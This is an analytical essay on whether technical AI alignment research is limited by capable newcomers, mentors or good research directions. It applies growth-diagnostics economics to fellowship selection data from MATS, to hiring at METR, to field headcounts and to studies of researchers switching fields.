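# What limits technical alignment research: researchers, mentors or research directions

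## What does it mean to say that a research field is constrained?

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than a hundred contributors, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that current work leans towards behaviour. Some researchers adjust training so that a model behaves better. Others examine the inside of a trained network to find out what it computes, read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, or design safeguards that would hold even against a model trying to get round them. A few do mathematics about agents that nobody has built yet. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts the published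 work into dozens of research directions. A direction is a problem together with a way of attacking it that several researchers can share. The review covers "technical AI safety", a wider category that includes most technical work meant to stop future AI systems from doing large unintended harm. Many headcounts use this wider category too.

AI companies, nonprofits, universities and governments employ people to do this work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws on a list of safety organisations that includes Anthropic, Google Research and Meta, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute also houses the Alignment Project, a £15 million research programme (*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 2026). Newcomers are people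 in their first years in the field, whether students or established researchers from other fields. They often enter through a fellowship, a funded programme of weeks or months in which a mentor, who is an experienced researcher, supervises their research projects.

The people who fund and staff technical alignment research disagree about what limits it. Some think the field has too few capable researchers, others too few experienced people to train them, and others too few research directions worth working on. Each answer implies a different way to spend the next million pounds. All three are true in a loose sense, since any field would benefit from more good people, more supervision and better ideas. Choosing between them requires a stricter definition of a constraint.

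### Binding constraints and marginal products

In development economics, *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) sets out to explain why governments that carried out long lists of recommended reforms often got little growth in return. It splits the effect of any single reform into a direct gain and the sum of its side effects on everything else that is wrong with the economy. Nobody can work out most of the side effects beforehand, and in bad cases they turn the gain into a loss. The paper therefore advises governments to give up on the complete list and look for the reform with the largest direct effect, the one that loosens the "most binding" constraint.

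The marginal product of a research input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. A field's binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise useful output most, while increasing the others would add little.

Whether a field has a binding constraint depends on how easily its inputs can replace one another. Some are interchangeable, as when a government grant pays a salary as well as a foundation grant does. No single input of this kind limits the field, and a funder can buy whichever yields most for its price. Other inputs work only in combination. A second astronomer can't collect data while a colleague is using the only telescope, and a second telescope is no help without someone to operate it. When inputs must be combined, the marginal product of the plentiful one falls towards zero, and only more of the scarce one helps. Most real cases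 fall between these two extremes.

When one input grows and the rest do not, output may not grow either. Santos and Hani report in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, yet incomes on average did not follow. By 2005 Thailand had only reached the level of schooling that Ghana had in 2000, but Thailand's income per head had boomed while Ghana's had stagnated. Incomes lagged partly because many of the extra school years taught children very little, so the input grew less than the figures suggest. But Santos and Hani also conclude more generally that one cannot tell whether skills are the binding constraint by looking at skills alone. That depends on what the skilled people have to work with.

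### A worked example

Suppose that a field's useful output follows a simple rule:

useful output = D × min(R, s × M)

R is the number of capable newcomers, M the number of mentors, s the number of newcomers each mentor can supervise, and D the share of work that goes into directions that matter. The term min(R, s × M) is the smaller of the number of newcomers and the number of mentoring places, because in this toy field neither a newcomer without a mentor nor an unfilled place produces anything.

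Suppose there are 1,000 newcomers (R) and 100 mentors (M), and each mentor can take three newcomers (s). Then 300 newcomers have a mentor and 700 don't. If a fifth of those 300 work on something that matters (D = 0.2), output is 60. The table shows how various changes affect output, each made on its own from this starting point.

| Change | Newcomers with a mentor | Useful output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
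| None | 300 | 60 | – |
| 100 more newcomers | 300 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 more mentors | 330 | 66 | 6 |
| Each mentor takes 4 newcomers instead of 3 | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| D rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 30 |
| 50 more mentors | 450 | 90 | 30 |

Adding one newcomer does not increase research output, while adding one mentor increases it by 0.6. A recruitment drive could therefore double the number of applicants waiting without increasing output.

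The bottom two rows compare increases of different sizes. Raising D from 0.2 to 0.3 is a 50% increase, while adding ten mentors is a 10% increase. Increasing the number of mentors by 50% would also produce a gain of 30, so the example doesn't show that directions matter more than mentors. As long as mentors are scarce relative to researchers, a given percentage increase in M does as much as the same percentage increase in D. The choice between them then depends on whether it costs less to find and keep fifty good supervisors or to move a tenth of the field's work onto better problems. Salaries give some basis for estimating the first cost, but nobody knows the second.

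Adding mentors stops helping once there are 334, because every newcomer then has a place and the number of newcomers becomes the binding constraint. Raising D, the term for research directions, increases output at any mix of newcomers and mentors, because D multiplies whatever they produce.

These shortages also differ in how easy they are to see. A lack of mentors is visible because someone can count the 700 newcomers without one, and those newcomers complain. A low D is harder to notice. At D = 0.2, 240 of the 300 supervised newcomers are paid and publishing on things that will turn out not to matter, and most of them have no way of knowing it. Missing ideas don't show up in applications or job vacancies either. To estimate D, somebody has to judge the research itself, often years before the results are in.

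### What the formula leaves out

Some newcomers need no mentor. A professor of cryptography or statistics who moves into alignment may start producing within months. Adding 50 such people to the example raises output from 60 to 70, although mentors are just as scarce as before. The claim that newcomers add nothing therefore applies only to those who need supervision, and a recruiter who can tell the two groups apart may do very well even in a field limited by a shortage of mentors.

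A few newcomers bring new research directions. If one newcomer's idea raises D from 0.20 to 0.21, output rises by 3 units, as much as five more mentors would add. Such people are hard to identify from an application form, which is perhaps the best argument for admitting more newcomers than the mentors can comfortably handle. But if many newcomers all join the currently popular direction, they could lower D.

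The formula is also static, although some of this year's newcomers will supervise others in a few years, so R adds to M after a delay. It doesn't count mentors' own research, so it leaves out the work they give up when they take on students. It has no term for money, computing power or access to the newest models, and it assumes that capable newcomers and free mentors find each other. Santos and Hani distinguish a shortage of skills from a misallocation of skills, in which skilled people exist but do not reach the employers who need them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a synthesis of about three years of published material on hiring, suggests that there is a good deal of misallocation. Fellowships that receive thousands of applications can spend very little time on each one, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately, so promising people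 drop out more or less at random. A field in that position could report a shortage of researchers while turning good ones away.

### What each constraint would look like from outside

A diagnosis can be tested if it commits itself to signs that ought to be there. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, puts the rule as "If story A is correct, signals x, y, z must be present". For a research field the stories and their signs are roughly these:

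- If capable newcomers are scarce, posts stay unfilled, pay rises, and mentors have places they cannot fill.
- If mentors are scarce, programmes reject applicants who could do the work, mentors are full, and employers hold out for people who can work unsupervised.
- If money is scarce, sound proposals go unfunded. If money sits unspent, the constraint lies elsewhere, either in the supply of people and projects worth paying for or in the capacity to judge them.
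- If good directions are scarce, posts fill, mentors are busy and papers pile up, while the problems the papers address stay about as far from solution as before.

The economists' own cases show why quantities alone are a poor guide to what constrains an economy. In the 1990s Brazil and El Salvador both saved little and had workforces with few years of schooling, but Hausmann and colleagues used prices to show that their constraints differed. Brazil paid a real overnight interest rate of over 30 per cent at one point, had borrowed as much as it could abroad, and had about the highest returns to education in Latin America. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, banks with more cash than local borrowers wanted, and below-average returns to education. Low savings were holding Brazil back, while El Salvador lacked investments worth making. By the same reasoning, a small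 number of alignment mentors is weak evidence that mentors are the constraint, and how much people will give up to get one is better evidence.

Salaries are an unclear guide to what alignment research lacks. AI companies compete for the same machine-learning researchers to build products, so a rise in their pay is weak evidence about the value of one more alignment researcher. Much of the nonprofit side runs on donations, and its salaries reflect donors' budgets. Low acceptance rates are also weak evidence of a shortage of places, because they count hopeless applications, and a person who applies to five programmes may appear as five rejections. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, but also that many take fewer people than they have room for, which is hard to square with a simple shortage of mentors. Either the programmes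 see fewer capable applicants than the raw numbers suggest, or they select badly.

Money could also go unspent because grantmakers (people who find, judge and recommend projects for funders) lack time, even if there were plenty of researchers and ideas. The synthesis cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year between them, and that they are so short of time that they miss promising opportunities.

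Rodrik mentions a subtler sign that may apply to research fields better than pay or queues do. If a constraint binds, activities that depend heavily on the scarce resource should do worse than those that depend on it lightly. In a field short of mentors, directions that a newcomer can learn from published code and papers should grow quickly, while directions that take a long apprenticeship should stagnate, whatever their merits. But the easily learned directions might also be growing because they are better.

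### Why asking employers is not enough

One way to find out what a field lacks is to ask the people who hire for it. In late 2025, MATS, a large alignment fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, and that this makes them extremely selective about whom they hire. The interviews are useful evidence that supervision is short inside those organisations, but weaker evidence about the field's binding constraint.

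An employer knows about its own vacancies, but the binding constraint concerns the output of the whole field. The employer's needs and the field's needs differ whenever someone else receives part of the benefit. An organisation that trains a newcomer who then leaves for a competitor has paid the full cost of adding a researcher to the field, so organisations will tend to want less mentoring than would be good for the field. Hausmann and colleagues build their theory on such gaps between an activity's value to those who carry it out and its value to everybody.

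The word "shortage" is also ambiguous. American worries about a lack of scientists and engineers led Alchian, Arrow and Capron to ask, in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (1958), in what sense a shortage can exist at all. An employer who cannot fill a post at the salary on offer may face a real scarcity or may be offering too little. The word "talent" is unclear too. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, promoted the idea of "talent gaps" in 2015, but the term caused so much confusion that the organisation published a correction in 2018, *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. Its first point was that problem areas lack specific skills, and almost never talent in general.

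Surveys miss some shortages. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the example of an organisation that fails to find a new leader until one of its researchers takes over out of duty. The post is then filled, so the shortage is no longer visible from outside. A lack of research directions is even harder to detect, because the people who answer such surveys mostly run the existing directions and hire for them. Someone who leads an interpretability team can say how many more researchers the team could use, but is badly placed to judge whether the field should have half as many interpretability teams. The paper also acknowledges that it relies heavily on a handful of people and organisations, above all MATS, which connects newcomers with mentors. The employers may still be right, but ten surveys of the same circle are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations.

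### What other sciences can add, and where the comparison strains

Surveys record opinions about what would happen if an input changed, but sometimes an input does change, for reasons unrelated to the field's own progress. Economists call such an event a natural experiment when it changes the input for some people and not for others, which lets them estimate its effect. El Salvador had something close to one when the money that emigrants sent home rose dramatically, giving the country a large new source of savings. Investment did not change, and domestic saving fell by almost as much as remittances grew, which should not have happened if savings had been the binding constraint.

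Sciences have had similar shocks. Foreign researchers have arrived in a discipline all at once, departments have lost their senior professors, and governments have doubled a research budget within a few years. In the formula's terms, these events change R, M or the money while the rest stays roughly constant, so an observer can measure a marginal product that employers can only guess at. The measurement holds for one field at one moment. As some constraints are relaxed, others start to bind. Hausmann and colleagues describe how the Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until its weak institutions, which had mattered little at first, helped cause a banking crisis. A result from mathematics or biomedicine shows how a particular mix of people, supervision and ideas behaved, and applying it to alignment requires arguing that alignment has a similar mix.

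Evidence from other sciences may not apply to alignment research, partly because alignment may have a deadline. Many people in the field believe that alignment must be solved before AI systems become much more capable, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* speaks of growing very fast to finish "on time". Most other sciences have had no such deadline. A study that follows careers over twenty years would count discoveries made in year fifteen among a training programme's benefits, but if the useful period for alignment research is five years, those discoveries would come too late. Under a deadline, training newcomers can take mentors away from current work without producing results in time, even if it would be worthwhile in the long run.

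Technical alignment research is also hard to measure because much of it happens inside companies. The *Singapore Consensus* argues that competitors have a common interest in sharing safety research, but makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Historians of mathematics can count nearly everything mathematicians published, whereas Arb Research's map of the field uses only public information, and its compilers concede that their estimates are therefore off by an unknown factor.

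The most serious difficulty is that alignment has no agreed measure of progress. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find three ideals of alignment: systems that reliably do the tasks people give them, systems that do not worsen social harms, and systems that do not end up seizing control. Work that advances one can set back another. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce the spread of misinformation, but to someone who fears a takeover it may be a step backwards, because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. If researchers disagree about which results count as progress, they will disagree about D even when they have seen all the results.

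Narrower measures, such as safety benchmarks, also have problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One widely reported test of social bias agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models and also found that the rankings differed. Across only seven of the models, two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across all 18 the correlation was +0.02, so the apparent trade-off was an accident of the small sample. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38 per cent of the benchmarks it reviewed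 tied their definitions to an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard.

Studies of other sciences usually measure output in papers, citations or patents. In alignment, these counts would track the number of people at work, the min(R, s × M) part of the formula, fairly well. They would be a much worse measure of D, because a paper on a direction that leads nowhere adds as much to a publication count as any other, and may be cited more if the direction is crowded.

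## How large is alignment research, and does it lack capable applicants?

The most detailed headcount covers technical AI safety, a wider category than alignment research. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed 70 organisations and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had working on technical safety (two half-time researchers make one FTE). The 67 organisations still active had an estimated 604 FTEs in total. McAleese's earlier estimate, for 2022, was about 300.

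For each organisation, McAleese checked the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made an "intuitive guess". This works well enough for small nonprofits. The list has 31 FTEs at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, and METR had 35 staff a year later. Companies are harder to estimate. The list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and readers objected that the first two figures looked too small. McAleese replied that the count includes only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and may miss many staff who do some safety work alongside other things. The list also overcounts somewhat, because it includes 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train other researchers or give them somewhere to work.

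The doubling since 2022 is less certain than the 2025 total. On the newer list, the organisations that existed by 2022 already add up to about 385 FTEs, so some of the apparent growth comes from a longer list. That figure is also unreliable, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The assumption inflates the early years, so McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year may be too low. One reader noticed that the update had raised the figures for past years and expected the same to happen again, since organisations tend to enter such lists years after they begin the work. On that reasoning, the true figure for 2025 was 50 to 100 per cent higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200.

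An academic who works on technical safety also objected that the method finds people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations but overlooks researchers who do similar work in ordinary university departments. Chinese institutes are probably underrepresented for the same reason. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists a reliable 2026 headcount among the things the field should publish but hasn't. That spring, the organisers of one training programme wrote that there were a few thousand researchers, but they included policy researchers and did not explain the figure.

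### Papers from outside the safety organisations

Publications offer a partial check, because they include people whom lists of safety organisations miss. In 2026 a small project used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was placed in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 as safety papers.

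| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's headcount doubled. Most of the extra papers came from outside the organisations in that headcount. The project also searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations, fellowships and funders. It found a link in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. More than four-fifths of recent safety papers at these conferences therefore have no visible tie to the organisations that headcounts cover.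 The project estimates that it missed about a tenth of such links, which would hardly change this result.

It is unclear how many of those authors are alignment researchers. The error estimate covers only the links, not the classification, and the project admits that the border between safety and neighbouring topics is fuzzy. A third of the 2,328 papers concern adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards. This is mostly work on attacking models to find weaknesses or protecting them from people who try to trick them, and many people would call it security. Counting conference papers also misses the blog posts, preprints and company reports in which a good deal of alignment work appears. Still, machine learning evidently has plenty of people who are able and willing to write a safety paper. If alignment lacks capable researchers, it must lack people who will work on it full-time, or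 who have skills that a conference paper does not require.

### Two thousand applicants for 126 offers

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 per cent, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage of the application. Many other fellowships had acceptance rates below 3 per cent, but *Talent Constraints* still expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026.

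That would be three or four fellows for every researcher in McAleese's count. If four-fifths of them stayed in the field, it would have to absorb 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, about three times its 2025 headcount. Judging by the headcounts, it had been growing by about 100 a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap. One large programme, SPAR, is remote, accepts part-timers and pays no stipend, and it took about 300 people in a single round. Some fellows work on policy, and others are counted more than once. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which covered over 600 profiles from nine fellowships, found that more than 10 per cent of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, and that 21.5 per cent had done more than one when earlier fellowships were also counted. Even with generous allowances for all this, either the headcount is far too low or many fellows do not end up in full-time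 safety research.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. A language model first removed the applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, only one in ten. Automated scoring of research experience, technical skill and soft skills then cut the field to 804, whom the mentors' research groups reviewed. The groups advanced 519 of them, for example to a test task or an interview, and ranked 189 as people they would consider taking. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7 per cent of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

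Only those 63 applicants are known to have met a mentor's standard without getting a place. The figure is a minimum, because a mentor with one place has little reason to rank a tenth choice. MATS therefore turned away between 63 and several hundred capable people that summer, well short of the 2,000 that the acceptance rate might suggest.

### METR's empty posts

Some employers say they cannot find people at any salary they can offer. METR was advertising posts that paid up to $503,000 a year, according to an August 2026 Business Insider report relayed by 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wanted to make it several times larger and said it could raise the money but could not find the people. One of its researchers said he would be very happy to see the field's workforce grow tenfold.

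A field can have many applicants and still have unfilled jobs if employers need an uncommon combination of abilities. Suppose a job requires someone who can run a research project without supervision, knows the safety literature, and can build reliable software, and that a tenth of applicants have each ability, independently of the others. Of 2,000 applicants, two will have all three. If all 2,000 apply to five employers with one such job each, three jobs will stay empty despite nearly 10,000 rejections. Doubling the number of applicants would add only two more suitable people. But 54 of the original 2,000 have two of the three abilities, so teaching a few of them the third would achieve more than a recruitment campaign. In reality, the abilities surely go together to some extent, which would make the shortage milder.

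The numbers are invented, but hiring managers did tell MATS in its 23 interviews that they prefer people who need no supervision. METR also limits whom it can hire. It takes no money from the leading AI companies or their staff, and it pays salaries similar to those companies' but offers no shares. Shares in a fast-growing AI company can be worth a great deal, so half a million dollars may still be a low offer. Someone involved in METR's hiring has also written that it tries not to draw people away from other good safety work, and that only two or three of its staff had come from full-time technical safety jobs. An outside observer disputed how much this meant, because they recognised about half the staff as people who had been around the field for years.

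METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks more employees of AI companies might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation. If he is right, suitable people already exist but work elsewhere. METR's vacancies are good evidence that few experienced researchers are willing to leave industry, but they do little to show that the field needs more fellowship applicants.

Legislation could worsen the scarcity. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people are available to staff the independent auditors that lawmakers want. A bill in Massachusetts would require annual audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety practices, and separate evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Auditors would need people who understand both the models and how companies govern themselves. Supporters of such auditing are warning about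 the shortage, and training people for the work may take longer than many expect.

### How good is the selection?

Programmes could also be causing some of the shortage by rejecting people who would have done well. MATS (2026) analysed applications to five of its own cohorts. In three of them, a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one on a coding test 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among the people who got in, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work. MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

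Other parts of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) combined test scores, education, declared skills and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together these explained 8 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort, 34 per cent in the next and 26 per cent in the third. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, so some of that fit is probably due to chance.

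But this evidence also makes the selection look worse than it is, because mentors rate only the people who got in. A test can exclude unsuitable applicants well and still be useless for ranking the few who remain. For 2026, research groups almost never ranked applicants from the bottom of the automated scoring, although that shows only that the groups and the scoring agreed. MATS itself describes fine ranking within the top fifth as largely guesswork, so many of the people who just missed a place were probably as promising as some who got one. MATS also found that returning applicants do better than first-timers, mostly because they pass the early stages more often. Evidently some people the programme rejects get in later, if they are able to apply again.

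One finding does favour the view that capable applicants are scarce. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 through four cohorts, even though MATS changed how it chose fellows, and MATS concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. (MATS staff had earlier said publicly that mentors' ratings were rising consistently.) This inference is fragile because mentors may rate fellows against the others they have just met, which would keep the average flat however good the cohort was. Their ratings for separate qualities are also so closely correlated that they seem to reflect one overall impression.

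Fellowships leave some places empty, and *Talent Constraints* suggests that governance programmes may struggle to find applicants who meet the basic requirements. But a firm cut-off on a noisy score would also leave places empty while equally good applicants fall just below it. Programme staff have reasons to set the cut-off too high, because a weak fellow visibly takes up a mentor's time for months, while staff don't see the later careers of people they wrongly rejected.

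Rejected and discouraged applicants tend to blame the selection process. In replies to *Talent Constraints*, one reader pointed out that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe and few are open to people elsewhere, and another complained of applying repeatedly without success. These complaints cannot show that the people making them were good enough, but they fit a MATS finding that references from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind. Using such references is sensible if they are informative, but it also favours people who already know someone in the field.

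People also disagree, more fundamentally, about what "capable" means. One critic of MATS argues that a falling acceptance rate is a warning sign because, as the programme becomes a route to some of the best-paid jobs in the world, it attracts more people who want those jobs and care little about the danger from AI. The critic thinks MATS has become good at finding machine-learning skill, but doesn't consider that skill scarce. MATS staff reply that most mentors want people who can carry out research well, and think that judgement about what to work on can be learned on the job. If the critic is right, the field could have thousands of able applicants and still not have enough of the people it needs.

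### Where alumni go

Fellowships usually cite their alumni's careers as evidence of their value. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded a safety organisation. *Talent Constraints* gives a similar figure for several fellowships combined, but advises treating it with caution and suggests that less prestigious programmes probably do worse.

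"Working on AI safety" can mean doing independent research or a PhD as well as having a job at a safety organisation. The *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* covers fellows who stayed on for extra months of research. Within five months of finishing, 61 per cent worked full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent did some safety-related work, but only 6 per cent had jobs at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were taking PhDs, and 17 per cent had not found employment. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* also lists three earlier alumni who were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful.

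Later results look better but are harder to trust. In a 2025 survey by MATS (2026), the results table shows that at least 83 per cent of respondents in every cohort were at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying text gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent or more. The 123 respondents were volunteers, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

Even a perfect survey would not show what the programme caused. MATS picks people who already want to work in AI safety and have the skills, so many would have found a way in without its help. It may also change who gets a job without changing how many people do the work. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the field, but a stronger CV mostly helps one candidate beat another, which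 is useful to the field only if it helps employers choose better or leads them to fill a post they would have left empty.

A fairer test would compare applicants who just got an offer with those who just missed one. Ranking near the cut-off is so noisy that the two groups should be much alike, so following both for a few years would show how much difference a place makes to a career.

### Generalists instead of researchers

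Some people who run these programmes now think the field is recruiting for the wrong jobs. The Generator Residency is a three-month programme for generalists, meaning people who manage programmes and staff, recruit, assess grants or found organisations. In April 2026 its organisers argued that each additional researcher was adding less, especially outside the top tenth. They counted about 20 research fellowships, and only seven or so for everyone else, with around 300 fellows a year. In their experience, a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may draw hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who meet the core requirements, and sometimes none.

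*Talent Constraints* points out that a capable head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. When many people are already waiting to do research, someone who creates places for them could add more than another aspiring researcher would. But the usual career path leads people towards research instead, since fellowships select for research ability, technical jobs tend to pay better, and even the students who organise university safety groups mostly want to become researchers.

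The evidence is thin, however. It consists of the organisers' own experience and talks with about 30 senior people, and it accompanied an advertisement for their programme. They call generalists the binding constraint but decline to make a strong claim that generalists have more impact than researchers. At most, they have shown that good generalists are harder to recruit than researchers, not that one more would raise the field's output by more. The field may also be searching too narrowly. A reader of *Talent Constraints* objected that environmental, labour and health movements employ tens of thousands of people with experience of building organisations. But the post holds that even junior field-builders need a deep knowledge of AI safety, which outsiders would lack. The Residency's organisers likewise think that outsiders can handle finance or law, but that running a research programme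 requires an understanding of the field.

The selection problem also applies to their claim about the top tenth. The best researchers may well contribute far more than the rest, but if MATS cannot reliably rank its own strongest applicants, nobody can use an application form to admit only the top tenth.

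## How much do newcomers add to a scientific field?

Alignment research is too young to have many complete careers, so its records can't show how much one more recruit will eventually contribute. Older sciences have decades of career records, and newcomers' contributions in those sciences varied greatly with how they entered the field.

### Researchers who change subject

Established scientists who switch fields are already trained, but their papers are less likely to be highly cited if the research is far from their earlier work. Ryan Hill and colleagues measured this in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), using millions of scientific papers and patents. They compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited before. Citing the usual mix counted as no pivot, and citing none of the old journals counted as the maximum. Papers close to their authors' earlier work were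 about three times as likely as those furthest from it to be among the most-cited 5% of their field. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Researchers who change subject may differ from those who stay, since someone who has run out of ideas has more reason to leave. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for outside events that led researchers to move. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who had built on it have to find a new direction, and their later work had less impact than that of comparable colleagues. In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic led people from all over science to start writing about the virus, many of them far from their usual subject. COVID papers drew far more citations than other papers of the time, but among them, those whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier work had the least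 impact.

Switching fields can be worthwhile despite a citation penalty. If a switcher is half as likely to find something important, but important findings are three times as valuable in the new field, the move raises the expected value of their work by half. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised its data but thought it had under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the pattern, and questioned the use of journals to define research areas. Citations to a switcher's own papers also don't measure any benefit to colleagues who adopt a method the switcher brings from another field. Outsiders sometimes revive a subject, as when they enter it after its leading scientist dies.

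PhD admissions committees also penalise applicants for changing fields, but only slightly. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a pivot of average size lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 per cent. Having a recommender in the target field may remove about three-quarters of the penalty, though this estimate was statistically significant only on the study's two alternative measures of distance between fields, not on its main one. The estimate is consistent with MATS's finding that references from people at AI safety organisations help applicants most. But admission decisions can't show whether the rejected switchers would have done worse research.

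### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones, one of Hill's co-authors, had earlier suggested why switching might become harder. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2009), he argued that each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything. As results accumulate, people can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialize more narrowly, which makes them more dependent on teams. Jones found signs of both among inventors.

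A mature field can therefore absorb many newcomers without speeding up. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each researcher now contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the rate of doubling, though each doubling now adds far more transistors.

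In a young field, the same reasoning favours newcomers. Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg studied the ages at which Nobel laureates did their prizewinning work. Those ages tended to rise over the twentieth century, but in physics they fell while quantum mechanics was new. According to Live Science's *The Stroke of Genius Strikes Later in Modern Life*, the share of physics laureates who did their prizewinning work by the age of 30 peaked at 31 per cent in 1923, and the share who did it by 40 peaked at 78 per cent in 1934. Physicists of that period cited mostly recent papers. Weinberg told the Kellogg School of Management (2011) that older scientists therefore seemed to have no advantage from knowing more of the field. Scientific American reported that Jones and Weinberg think another revolution could make discoverers younger again.

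*Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a critique of Jones, goes further and argues that new discoveries often make what people previously had to learn unnecessary. Its main example is the replacement of circular planetary orbits with ellipses, which it says required none of the elaborate older astronomy. Johannes Kepler, who made the change, had in fact worked through the older models in detail and relied on another astronomer's decades of observations. But his discovery did reduce what his successors had to learn, and they are the relevant comparison for anyone who enters a field just after such a change.

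Much current alignment research concerns systems that did not exist five years ago, so its experts have only a short head start, and a newcomer can catch up on the recent papers in months. Catching up takes longer for work that also requires deep mathematics or experience training large models, because those skills are as slow to learn as ever. A young field has also had little time to write down what its members know. Soviet mathematics shows how much unwritten knowledge can matter, even when the papers are published.

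### The Soviet mathematicians

American organisations had been translating Soviet scientific journals since 1949, but American mathematicians made little use of Soviet work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the share of their citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even the share going to papers from before 1990 was 40 per cent above the earlier trend. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, turned out to know the methods for it.

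Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), found that Americans who worked on the same subjects as the newly arrived Soviet mathematicians published less than before.

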